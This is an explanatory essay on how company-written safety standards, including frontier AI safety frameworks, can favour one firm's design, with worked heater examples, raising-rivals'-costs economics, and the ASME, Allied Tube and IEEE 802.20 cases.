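# Company-written safety standards and competition in frontier AI

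## What a safety standard is, who writes it and how it gains force

A safety standard is a written set of requirements or test methods that a product or process must meet to count as safe enough. Gas stoves, extension cords, boilers and X-ray machines all have them. Government agencies write some, but in the United States private organisations write far more, often through committees that include the product's makers. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990), which compares the two systems, cites a government count of about 32,000 private standards from some 420 organisations in 1983. Most cover routine matters such as the size of screw threads, but Cheit estimated that a thousand or more seriously affect the public. At the time, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private non-profit testing organisation, had over five hundred safety standards in force, while the federal Consumer Product Safety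 Commission had adopted about a dozen since 1973.

A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), develops and publishes standards through committees. ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study of AI standards by Roberts and Ziosi, uses the same definition. Firms that will later have to meet a standard can help form that consensus. A company-written standard is one whose text, central model or test method came from one or more of these firms. Companies have the same dual role in frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models. Developers publish their own safety policies, which they call frontier safety frameworks, and companies also help write the European Union's AI standards.

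### What a standard contains

A simple safety standard for portable electric heaters might have five parts (the figures here are invented). The definitions establish what counts as a portable heater. The scope limits the standard to household models, which excludes heaters for building sites. The requirement is that the heater must not start a fire if it falls over. That is too vague for a laboratory to test, so the standard also needs a test method, in which the laboratory runs the heater at full power for half an hour, tips it face down onto cotton cloth and waits ten minutes. The pass threshold might be no flame and no cloth hotter than 200°C in each of ten trials.

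Somebody had to choose the cotton, the ten minutes and the 200 degrees. A heater that now passes could fail if the test used a different cloth or a longer wait.

Checking a product or a firm against a standard is called conformity assessment. The maker can do the checking and declare the result, or an outside laboratory can do it. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products and monitor their factories, and a product that passes may carry the UL label. UL also writes the standards it tests against, so it earns fees from applying thresholds it sets itself. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits American standards bodies. Under its rules for those bodies (ANSI, 2025), a standard may call for independent testing but may not specify which laboratory does it or require anyone to buy a proprietary product.

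### Design, performance and process requirements

A committee can attack the same hazard in quite different ways. A design requirement fixes how a product must be built, a performance requirement fixes the result it must achieve, and a process requirement fixes the procedures a firm must follow and document. For the heater:

| Kind of requirement | A rule against heater fires | What a checker examines |
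|---|---|---|
| Design | The base must hold a switch that cuts the power when the heater tilts past 45 degrees | The switch |
| Performance | The heater must not ignite cotton cloth within ten minutes of falling on it | The test result |
| Process | The maker must list the ways the heater could start a fire, choose a safeguard for each, keep records and repeat the exercise every year | The maker's records |

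Suppose an engineer invents a heating element that never gets hot enough to burn cloth. Without a switch, a heater that uses this element passes the performance rule but fails the design rule. Under the process rule, the maker can record the element as the safeguard, but a checker who reads only the records learns little about whether it works.

American policy has leaned towards performance requirements since the early 1990s. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, successive presidents ordered agencies to specify objectives where feasible and let firms decide how to comply, so that firms could find cheaper ways to reach the same end. In practice, though, rules usually combine performance and design requirements. A regulator may require protective equipment, which is a design requirement, and also require that the equipment pass a fire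 test. Hueth and Melkonyan built a model in which a mix of design, performance and process standards is efficient, partly because firms may know more than regulators about relative costs.

The label "performance-based" can mislead. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* notes that some professionals use it for rules that require risk analysis and a management programme. These are process requirements, which let a firm choose its own technology but "literally tell firms how to manage themselves" and set no limit on the remaining risk. The National Academies put safety-case rules in the same group. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

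### From proposal to published text

IEEE, a professional society for electrical and electronics engineers, writes standards through its Standards Association (IEEE SA), and its procedure is fairly typical. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* gives a committee six months from the first decision to file a project request, which asks for permission to start. An approved project has four years to finish unless the board extends it. ANSI also requires a public notice at this stage for texts intended to become American National Standards. If anyone objects in writing within 30 days that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing standard, the two sides must meet to discuss whether there is a compelling need for the project, though the outcome isn't binding unless the standards body agrees to be bound.

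A working group then drafts the text. IEEE SA opens the meetings to all interested parties, and participants must disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for them to attend. Participants who hide a sponsor can lose their vote.

The finished draft goes to a ballot, and the voters may include people who did not help write it. IEEE (2023) requires 75% approval, and the group must consider every negative vote that comes with a comment, even after the draft has reached 75%. ANSI gives a lower threshold as an example, in which a majority of the members vote and two-thirds of those voting approve. ANSI's rules also let the public comment. The standards body must try to resolve each relevant objection, tell the objector in writing what it decided and why, and show any unresolved objections to the voters, who may change their votes.

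A higher board gives final approval. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* require a vote of 75% of the board members present, who check that the group followed the rules and reached consensus. The board hears appeals about procedure but not about technical decisions. ANSI's review board has somewhat wider powers, since it must reject a standard that it finds unfair or contrary to the public interest, but it too relies mainly on evidence about procedure. Nobody above the committee repeats the technical work, so these later reviews are unlikely to catch a bad test that the working group chose and the balloters approved.

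After a standard is published, users will disagree about what its clauses mean. An official interpretation can decide whether a product passes without a vote on new text. ANSI allows only the body that maintains a standard to interpret it officially, and requires each body to have a policy on doing so. IEEE does not offer interpretations. An American National Standard lapses after five years unless the body revises it, reaffirms it or obtains an extension. An extension cannot keep it in force beyond ten years.

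### Who votes and who pays

IEEE SA runs two kinds of project. In the individual method, each person has a vote and is supposed to base it on their own qualifications and experience. In the entity method, the members are organisations, such as companies, universities and government agencies, and each sends a representative who may vote as the organisation instructs.

Both methods have weaknesses. With individual voting, a company could in principle enrol forty engineers and collect forty votes. If IEEE SA's board finds that one party dominates, it by default merges the votes of everyone affiliated with that party into one. Entity voting prevents this problem by giving each organisation a single vote and requiring it to declare that it is not knowingly funding another voter to influence the result. But an entity project needs only three voting members to remain valid. Organisations that have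 not joined IEEE SA may watch the meetings, and may speak if the chair allows it, but cannot obtain the draft.

Megaproject compares the two methods within IEEE's power engineering society. It describes the purpose of individual standards as protecting the public welfare and that of entity standards as ensuring that organisations' "interests are represented". This probably makes the individual method look more independent of companies than it is, because engineers whose employers pay for their travel know what those employers want.

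ANSI addresses the problem by seeking balance among committee members. It sorts them into interest categories, considering at least producers, users and a general-interest group. Its traditional criterion for safety standards is that no category holds more than a third of the seats, but ANSI can approve a different formula, and a committee that lacks balance is required only to look for more members. Nobody tests for dominance until an interested party complains in writing. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces rules like these to antitrust law, trade law, public purchasing requirements and institutional norms.

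The right to join a standards committee is of little use to someone who cannot afford to take part. Standards bodies mostly do not pay committee members, so the members or their sponsors must cover their time and travel. Steven Winter, an architect who ran a building-research firm, said in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Codes and standards stand to benefit from the expertise of engineers* that without a sponsor the firm could not afford to send someone to two or three meetings a year for four or five years. That is a small expense for a large manufacturer. The problem is worst for consumers. ANSI (2025) does not require standards bodies to fund consumer participation, although some do, and ANSI and several partners have run a fund for this purpose since May 2022. Cheit, writing three decades earlier, found no genuine consumer representatives on most private committees.

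### How a voluntary text becomes hard to avoid

Standards bodies usually call their standards voluntary and cannot fine a firm that ignores one, but others pressure firms to comply. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), described how this worked for the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. Many state and local governments adopted the code into law with little or no change. Testing laboratories would not normally list a product that failed to meet it, many insurers would not cover a building that departed from it, and many inspectors, contractors and distributors would not use a product outside it.

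A private standard gains force most directly when the law refers to it. A US agency can cite a private standard in a regulation, which makes the standard as binding as the rest of the regulation. According to the federal guidance page *Incorporation by Reference*, archived in 2009, the main use of this practice is to make private technical standards enforceable, and members of the public must generally pay for a copy. Agencies have sometimes adopted standards carelessly. Cheit describes how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted private standards wholesale, for everything from toilet seats to stepladders, including some that were essentially defunct.

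European law has a less strict version, called the presumption of conformity. Regulators presume that a product meeting a recognised standard also meets the corresponding law. A maker may comply in another way but must then prove compliance without the presumption. Roberts and Ziosi expect standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to work this way for the EU's AI Act. World Trade Organization rules also encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions.

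Governments are large customers as well as lawmakers. In Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to ones they write themselves, partly to save the government money. Agencies can depart from this policy, but *Selecting and Developing Requirements Documents*, part of one agency's purchasing rules, requires the contracting office to submit a determination that the voluntary standard is unlawful or impracticable. Private buyers can be just as strict. The retailer J. C. Penney, for example, wrote safety standards into its purchase orders.

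Some insurers write their own standards as well as refusing cover. The Factory Mutual system, which dates from 1835, develops loss-control standards for the businesses it insures and employs inspectors to apply them.

Courts also put pressure on manufacturers to meet standards, though less predictably. When an injured person sues a manufacturer for negligence, the court asks whether the manufacturer took reasonable care, and either side can cite a published standard. Meeting the standard does not usually settle the case, but falling short of it makes the manufacturer look careless. Cheit's case studies suggest that committees consider liability when they write standards. Fear of it helped explain why they left some provisions vague and moved others to an appendix, and it explained their behaviour better than fear of antitrust law did.

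Over time, complying with a standard can become habit. Gas utilities generally would not install or service an appliance that was not certified to the gas industry's standards, and people in the trade told Cheit that nobody could sell an electric appliance in America without a UL listing. By contrast, 50 AI standards experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi reported low adoption of international AI standards, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Roberts and Ziosi also point out that AI models have buyers in many sectors, so no single group of large customers can force a standard on suppliers as a big retailer can.

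### Why companies supply the experts

Companies take part in standards committees partly because they can pay to attend and have a strong interest in tests their products may fail. They also have information that nobody else has, including test results, failure reports and the knowledge of engineers who have spent years on the product. Sometimes they have nearly all the evidence. A private association of industrial hygienists publishes exposure limits for about 600 workplace chemicals, and Cheit cites a study that found important or total reliance on unpublished company communications for 104 of them. Without the companies, the committee would have had much less evidence for those limits, but outsiders could not check the data the companies supplied.

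Cheit's comparison partly confirmed the usual view that government standards are stricter, but he also found that private groups could be surprisingly strict. Private groups tended to step in early and keep revising their standards, while agencies often waited for a disaster, then wrote one rule and never revisited it. Professional pride partly explains the private groups' strictness. In an earlier study of the home-appliance makers' association, which Cheit discusses, Michael Hunt found that the staff obtained stricter standards than the member companies would have supported.

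The question is when an author's knowledge improves a standard and when the author's interest distorts it. In *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition, provided that they rest on the merits of expert judgment and that the procedure keeps members with a stake in stifling rivals from biasing the result. The Court also called agreement on a product standard "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". A safety standard is meant to keep some products off the market, so a rival's failure to meet it does not show whether the author's knowledge or interest shaped the standard.

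## How a safety standard can favour one firm's design

A safety standard favours a design when it makes equally safe products of other designs more expensive or impossible to certify. A product is equally safe if, in the same use, it carries no more risk of the harms the standard is meant to prevent. The cost of certification includes tests, paperwork, any changes needed to pass, and sales lost while waiting. A standard can favour a design whether or not anyone intended it to. An engineer who has worked on one kind of heater for twenty years may write a test that suits it without thinking about competitors, but the maker of a different heater is just as disadvantaged as if the engineer had planned it.

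The tilt-switch rule for portable heaters favours one design because the maker of a heater whose element is too cool to start a fire must add a useless switch or stay out of shops that require a certificate. If the element did set fire to cloth in one fall out of fifty, the same rule would keep the heater off the market for a good reason. The firm that wrote the rule might profit just as much either way, so telling the two cases apart requires comparing the risks.

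Compatibility standards raise a different problem. They settle things like the shape of a plug or the format of a radio signal, so that products from different makers work together. The losing plug may have been perfectly good, but everyone gains from having one shape. Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, describe firms in such industries as choosing between a battle to establish a standard and ordinary competition within a shared one, and firms may disagree about which they prefer. Two heaters do not have to match, so uniformity is no reason to exclude one of them. And where the law, insurers and retailers all require a certificate, the maker of the excluded heater cannot fight it out in the market as the maker of an incompatible product sometimes can. (Some standards do both jobs. A plug has to fit the socket and must not give anyone a shock.)

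A company-written standard can favour the company's own design even without regulatory capture, in which a government agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The firm's engineers draft the clause, the standards committee approves it, and an honest agency that is short of engineers copies it into law.

### Where favour can enter

Suppose one firm makes a hot, narrow heater with a tilt switch and supplies most of the text for a new standard. A rival makes an equally safe heater, a wide, low panel with a cool element and no switch. The standard could put the rival at a disadvantage at any of eight points. The clauses in this example are invented.

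| Part of the standard | Clause that suits the author | Effect on the cool panel |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The standard covers only heaters with a glowing element | It cannot get a certificate at all |
| Definitions | "Safe state" means that the power is off | It stays on after a fall, so it never reaches a safe state |
| Built-in assumptions | Every heater falls over once a year | It gets no credit for being hard to knock over |
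| Metric | Seconds from the fall until the power cuts out | It has no score, although the cloth stays cool |
| Test setup | The laboratory leaves the fallen heater under a thick quilt for ten hours | It fails in a situation that almost never arises at home |
| Threshold | The cloth must stay below 80°C | It warms the cloth to 95°C, far too cool to start a fire, and fails |
| Accepted evidence | Five years of accident records | Its maker has sold it for one year |
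| Later interpretation | An official reading says that a "protective device" must have moving parts | It passed last year and fails this year |

Anyone can spot the scope clause in a minute. The quilt and the 80 degrees are harder, because an outsider would need to know how both heaters behave under other quilts and at other limits, and often only the makers have run those trials. (AI models present a similar difficulty, since their scores can depend on the prompts, tools and budget an evaluator gives them.)

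Each clause also has a decent argument behind it, since people do drop quilts on heaters and accident records are better evidence than a maker's promise. But requiring five years of records keeps out every new design, even one much safer than anything on sale, because a design cannot build up a record while it is off the market.

In the extreme case, a standard excludes a rival's product entirely. Steel producers, for example, fought to keep plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, out of the National Electrical Code. Smaller handicaps can also add up. If three clauses each add $2 to the cost of a rival's heater, the $6 total may make the effort worthwhile for the firm that wrote the standard.

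### Why a handicap can pay

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained that a firm might want such clauses, even if it also has to pay for them, because it gains an advantage when its competitors' costs rise more than its own. The competitors then sell less, and the firm can raise its price or take their customers. Antitrust lawyers already worried about predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out smaller ones and hopes to win the money back later. Raising rivals' costs can work without a period of losses and without forcing rivals to close. *Exclusion and Antitrust* gives the example of the aluminium producer Alcoa, which allegedly contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from its competitors. Salop and Scheffman thought a mandatory product standard could cost the firm even less, since it might exclude rivals while being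 "virtually costless to the predator".

Their model has one large firm and a fringe of small ones that take the market price as given. The large firm sells to the buyers whom the fringe does not supply. When the small firms' costs rise, they supply less at any given price, which leaves more demand for the large firm. The strategy pays if, at the large firm's old level of output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. For small changes, it follows from their equations that

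price rise = increase in rivals' unit cost ÷ (1 + d ÷ (s × r))

where unit cost means the cost of making one more unit. The letter d stands for the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total sales fall when the price goes up by 1%. The elasticity of the rivals' supply, s, is the percentage by which their output grows when the price goes up by 1%, and r is their share of the market.

In a hypothetical market, buyers purchase two million heaters a year at $100 each, half from the firm that wrote the safety standard and half from its small rivals. A new clause in the standard adds $1 to the firm's cost per heater and $6 to the rivals'. If the elasticity of demand (d) is 0.5 and the elasticity of the rivals' supply (s) is 2, the price rises by $6 ÷ 1.5, or $4. Total sales fall by 2%, or 40,000 heaters. If the firm keeps its output at one million, the rivals lose all of those sales.

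| Group | Change per heater | Heaters sold or bought after the change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | $4 more in price, $1 more in cost: gains $3 | 1,000,000 | Gains $3.0 million |
| Rivals | $4 more in price, $6 more in cost: lose $2 | 960,000 | Lose about $2.0 million |
| Buyers | Pay $4 more | 1,960,000 | Lose about $7.9 million |

The three groups together lose about $6.9 million a year, which might be justified if the clause prevented enough fires but is a waste if the rivals' heaters were already as safe.

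The author's gain depends on several assumptions: all the heaters sell at the same price, no new firm enters, buyers do not value the clause enough to buy more heaters, and rivals have no cheaper way to comply. If rivals could comply for $2 a heater, the price would rise by only $1.33 and the author would gain 33 cents a heater. If the demand elasticity were 5, perhaps because buyers could easily switch to electric blankets, the original clause would raise the price by $1 and the author would gain nothing.

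Rivals do not always lose, either. Salop and Scheffman point out that a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can still raise the whole industry's profits if something keeps new firms out, demand is inelastic enough, and the cost of making one more unit rises by more than the average cost. So even a standard that every manufacturer on a committee supports may leave buyers worse off. But a standard that makes people trust a product can increase demand, and buyers may then be better off even at a higher price. All this is theory, and Salop and Scheffman did not measure the effect of any actual standard.

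### Costs that fall on every firm alike

Some compliance costs are the same however much a firm sells. According to Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. Suppose a standard requires a laboratory and a compliance department that together cost $50 million a year. That is 0.08% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $60 billion, but 25% for a firm with revenue of $200 million. If the smaller firm would otherwise have made a profit of $30 million a year, it now loses $20 million and will probably close or sell itself. Prices need not change at first, because a fixed cost does not affect the cost of making one more unit, but they may rise once the smaller firm has gone.

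The large firm also pays $50 million, so it gains only if the rival's departure earns it more than that. If it won half of the rival's $200 million in sales and kept 50 cents of each dollar after variable costs, it would only break even. The example also assumes that the small firm cannot share a laboratory with others or pass the cost on to its customers.

A safety standard that costs the same to meet with any design favours large firms, which is a different problem from favouring one design. A standard favours the design of the firm that wrote it if that firm's product can comply for less, for example because the standard requires a test rig that the firm built years ago and no other firm owns.

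Antitrust law will not catch every such case. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) proposed that courts judge exclusion by whether it puts rivals at a cost disadvantage large enough to give the firm monopoly power to raise its price. Wesley Liebeler, who criticised the proposal, noted that private plaintiffs already usually lost unless they could show harm to competition in the market as well as to themselves. On either view, an inventor whose safe heater fails a bad test may have no case if twenty other makers keep prices down, even though the standard favours those makers' design.

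### Whether the chair's employer matters

A firm that wants a favourable clause has to get it through a committee, and it helps to have the chair's support because chairs decide whether a group has reached consensus or needs to vote. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) compares four bodies that write communications standards, including the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols. IETF chairs can accept or reject participants' input, and participants have accused some chairs of favouring solutions preferred by the chairs' own employers. The IETF's appeal bodies found no conflict of interest in those cases, though this does not prove that the chairs were neutral. According to the study, the findings are a sign of how much trust and discretion the chairs enjoy.

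*Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) examines whether people become chairs because of who they are or who they work for. It uses 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people at the IETF and at 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile-phone standards. People take part in the IETF as individuals, whereas at 3GPP they represent member companies. Employees of large companies were over-represented among the chairs of both. Between 2014 and 2017, people from the 20 organisations with the most attendance made up 52% of attendees at 3GPP but 82% of chairs. At the IETF the figures were 20% and 37%.

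Much of the gap came from differences in experience. The average chair at 3GPP had been to about 113 meetings, twice as many as the average attendee, and the average chair at the IETF had been to three times as many. To separate the employer's effect from the person's, Baron and Kanevskaia followed people through 5,250 changes of employer. A company might hire someone because that person is about to become a chair, so they also looked at people whose employer changed through a merger or a spin-off. At the IETF, working for one of the five largest participants raised a person's chances of becoming a chair, though the effect was significant only at the 10% level in the analysis of mergers and spin-offs. At 3GPP they found no consistent effect.

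So the employer seems to matter more in the body where people are supposed to speak for themselves. One possible reason is that 3GPP expects partisanship and has rules to limit it. A chair and vice-chair there cannot come from the same group of companies, or the same region, unless nobody else is available. But this comparison covers only two organisations, which differ in many other ways. Baron's research centre at Northwestern University has also received money from Qualcomm, one of the five companies, and from Intel.

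Baron and Kanevskaia measured who becomes chair, so their results don't show whether the chair's employer then gets a more favourable standard. They also studied compatibility standards, so the results may not apply to safety committees. Ingvarson (2025) studied a subject closer to safety, how committees standardise risk management, and concluded that the chair is highly influential, as are people with good English. Simcoe, Waguespack and Fleming, in *What's in a (Missing) Name*, used a natural experiment at the IETF and found that participants pay more attention to proposals from high-status authors. That effect comes from the author's standing and may have little to do with the employer.

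There is better evidence about who takes part in writing standards. The trade outlet PYMNTS reports that six companies made 54% of the written contributions to 3GPP between 2016 and October 2023. *The Web We Weave* reports that the most active 10% of IETF participants wrote almost 44% of the emails and came from relatively few organisations, although influence has become somewhat less concentrated over time. A firm that writes a lot of the text has many chances to favour its own design, but finding out whether it did so requires checking the clauses.

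### How to test a clause

Three questions help show whether a safety standard favours one firm's design: whether an equally safe product of another design would pass, what it would cost its maker to pass, and who chose the clause that decides it. The heater with the cool element fails the tilt-switch rule even though it is equally safe, and its maker has to pay for a switch the heater doesn't need. If a switch manufacturer proposed the rule, the committee should have been suspicious.

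A standard is harder to judge when the company that wrote it may really have the safer design. Suppose the rival's heater stays cool only because a chip limits the current, and the switch manufacturer proposes that protection against fire must be mechanical. Its engineers say that chips fail, and they can point to their own record of four fires in 40 million heater-years (a heater-year is one heater in use for one year), or one per ten million. The rival has had no fires, but in only 500,000 heater-years.

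The accident records are not enough to establish whether the two designs are equally safe. The rival has had no fires and the switch manufacturer four, but the rival's record covers only 500,000 heater-years. At the switch manufacturer's rate, the expected number of fires in that much use would be 0.05, so a clean record is unsurprising. Even if the rival's true rate were six fires per million heater-years, sixty times the switch manufacturer's, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none so far.

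A laboratory can run a better test by deliberately disabling each component in turn, including the chip, then tipping the heater onto the cloth and measuring the temperature. If the cloth gets too hot, the rival's heater has a weakness that the clause rightly guards against, unless tilt switches fail just as badly. The laboratory should therefore jam the tilt switch as well, because switches do stick, and a trial that broke only chips would again favour the tilt-switch design.

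If the cloth stays cool, perhaps because a fuse takes over, the committee can drop the word "mechanical" and instead write a performance requirement that the cloth stay below 200°C after any single fault. Both designs could then pass. The rival would pay for one set of trials, perhaps $300,000, but would not have to redesign every heater it sells.

A firm that makes mechanical switches proposed the word "mechanical". The wording may still be right, since the firm may know more about failing chips than anyone else involved. But because the firm has a stake in the wording, the committee should ask for the failure data and have someone without a stake run the trials. It might not take these steps if a fire brigade had made the proposal.

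The trials may miss some of the ways a chip can fail, so the committee has to decide whether the rival or its buyers bear that risk. If it keeps the rival out until its accident record is as long as the switch manufacturer's, the rival will never be able to sell the heaters it needs to build that record. Unrestricted sales, however, may expose buyers to fires caused by a flaw the laboratory missed. The committee could instead allow sales of 100,000 heaters a year and require the maker to report every fire. But even if none of those heaters ever caught fire, it would take more than twenty years to show with reasonable confidence that the design matches the switch manufacturer's record. Because the hazard is so rare, the committee will have to rely mostly on the laboratory and whoever designs its trials.

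## How firms used votes, interpretations and patents in standards bodies

American court files and committee records show how firms have used standards against their rivals. One of the most detailed records concerns a letter about boilers.

### A letter about boiler safety

A heating boiler that runs short of water can burn dry or explode. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that requires every heating boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel before the water gets too low. The code is advisory, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) that 46 states had adopted it.

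McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for cutoffs for decades. Its device used a floating bulb that sank with the water until it tripped a switch. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling a fixed probe that cut the fuel when the water fell below it. Boiling water surges, so the surface could dip below the probe for a moment while the boiler still held plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a short time delay to avoid needless shutdowns.

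Early in 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer of McDonnell & Miller, switched to Hydrolevel. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted the code's section on heating boilers. James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, wording it so that they thought the answer would be no, and another McDonnell & Miller vice-president signed it.

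As usual, ASME's staff secretary forwarded the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who had helped write the question in it. ASME's procedures let a chairman reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as unofficial. The secretary signed Hardin's reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

The reply warned that with a time delay there was "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall to a dangerous level before the fuel stopped. The Court of Appeals later pointed out that an installer could prevent this by mounting the probe higher. If the water falls by at most one centimetre a minute and the delay lasts 30 seconds, a probe one centimetre above the minimum level would stop the fuel with at least half a centimetre to spare.

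McDonnell & Miller instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's cutoff did not meet the code. Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James had become chairman of the subcommittee. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the affair in 1974, ASME investigated but failed to discover James's part in the original letter, and praised him for being forthright. His role came out only in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

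Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had sold everything except the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer, a boiler insurer, for $75,000. The conglomerate ITT had a controlling interest in the insurer and bought McDonnell & Miller within a year of the meeting. ASME went to trial and lost. The original judgment was about $7.5 million, more than nine times the two settlements combined, but the Court of Appeals found the damages excessive and sent them back for recalculation.

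The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three. Hardin and James had acted for a company's benefit, but customers believed the letter because it carried ASME's name, and only ASME could set up safeguards across all its committees. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought this unfair to a non-profit that received 20,000 to 30,000 enquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and feared that ASME might stop answering them. The majority replied that ASME had already found a remedy by beginning to publish its written interpretations, and that reviewing them had turned up a few that needed correcting.

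Nobody changed the boiler code to hurt Hydrolevel, so an outsider who compared the text with the two devices would have found nothing wrong. It is harder to say whether McDonnell & Miller had also shaped the code itself. In 1973 one of its executives recommended keeping James on for his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies", and linked this to a market share of over 70%. This is good evidence that the company was trying to influence those bodies, but the executive was arguing for a colleague's job and may have exaggerated how well it worked.

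### Paid voters at a fire-code meeting

The steel companies that opposed plastic conduit relied on having enough votes. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. The code allowed steel conduit, and in 1978 Carlon, the plastic-conduit business of Indian Head, proposed adding a flexible plastic tubing that competed with steel. The panel of specialists responsible for that part of the code approved the proposal in December 1979. It then went to the association's 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide.

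Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to recruit people to vote against the proposal. According to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, Allied paid the membership dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees and sales agents. CaseBriefsCo's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* puts the total number of recruits at 230. Organisers at the meeting used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five of the recruits had not voted.

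There was a real safety argument against the tubing. It was made of polyvinyl chloride (PVC), which gives off toxic fumes when it burns, and people may take a long time to get out of a tall building. But a floor vote to accept or reject the tubing was a poor way to deal with the fumes. A committee could have limited the height of the buildings in which electricians might use it, as the 1984 edition of the code did by allowing it in buildings of up to three storeys. That limit suggests that the steel companies may have had a point about high-rises, but it does not justify keeping the tubing out of two-storey houses in 1981.

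Carlon sued Allied, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. The steel companies had spent a little over $100,000 on their voters. If Carlon had not sued, or had lost, keeping the tubing out would have cost them far less than those damages.

The plaintiff nearly lost when the trial judge threw out the verdict under the *Noerr* doctrine. This doctrine lets firms lobby the government for laws that harm their competitors without breaking antitrust law, because people have a right to petition their government. It is named after a 1961 case about a railway publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The judge reasoned that the fire association was much like a legislature, since so many states and cities adopted its code.

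The Court of Appeals reversed the judge's decision, and in 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to two. The association's members included companies with a financial reason to exclude competitors, and nobody had elected them to make law. Following the letter of the association's rules did not protect Allied, because a private body cannot make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules too weak to prevent it.

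The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's process for reaching consensus. It was not asked to decide whether the plastic tubing was safe, so the case is poor evidence on that question. Steel companies could still oppose plastic on its merits, and the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission told the Court of Appeals that giving a standards body accurate information about a rival's safety problems would generally be lawful. Allied had paid for 155 outsiders to vote, which was unusually easy to prove. A company whose employees had sat on the panel for twenty years would not have needed to do this.

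### IEEE's suspension of a wireless group

A third case comes from IEEE's 802.20 working group, which was writing a compatibility standard for mobile broadband that would work even in a vehicle travelling at 250 kilometres an hour. The case involved no lawsuit, and the standard did not concern safety. It is still relevant because IEEE also writes safety standards, and its officials left a detailed record of what they did when they began to suspect that one company had taken over the group.

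Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* describes how Qualcomm and other vendors at first slowed the 802.20 group down because a start-up called Flarion had a competing technology that stood to benefit. After Qualcomm bought Flarion for about $600 million, it began pushing to finish the standard by the end of 2006. Intel was backing a different technology, mobile WiMAX. In January 2006, according to International Business Times, the group narrowed its options to a joint proposal from Qualcomm and the Japanese company Kyocera, and Intel and Samsung objected.

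Participants in the IEEE's 802.20 working group voted as individuals, but the trade press estimated that Qualcomm held two-thirds to three-quarters of the votes. Consultants may have cast some of these. Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE* reported appeals by Intel and Motorola members, who alleged that consultants were voting as a bloc for Qualcomm. It also cited an analyst who said that the group's chairman, Jerry Upton, had acknowledged being a Qualcomm consultant. Fierce Network's *Editor's Corner* reported Qualcomm's complaint that Intel and Motorola were stalling because the new standard threatened WiMAX.

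Steve Mills, chair of IEEE's standards board, warned the 802.20 group in a May 2006 memo that disclosures of who participants worked for had been "materially incomplete" (memo reproduced in Mills, 2006, *Update on IEEE 802.20*). The board suspended the group in June. Mills attributed the suspension to a long series of appeals in an unusually bitter group and to a preliminary investigation that had found a lack of transparency and possible dominance (Mills, 2006, *Status of 802.20*).

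One of the appeals shows how a chairman can influence a choice of technology through procedure. In September 2005, the group approved a revised document on how it would choose among proposals. Just before the vote, the chairman, Upton, indicated that the changes were not significant. IEEE-SA's *IEEE Standard 802.20 Appeal Panel Decision* (2006) compared the two versions and found material changes. It concluded that the chairman had given "incorrect or misleading information" and that the group had broken its own rule giving voters four hours to review a motion.

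The people who appealed had complained that the new schedule left them too little time, but six months later they had still done little work on a proposal. An earlier panel had therefore ordered a new vote on the document but refused to restart the whole selection, which would have been unfair to participants who had met the deadline. Its members disagreed about what counts as misconduct. A minority wanted proof that the chairman meant to deceive, while the majority thought the lack of openness was enough to taint the vote.

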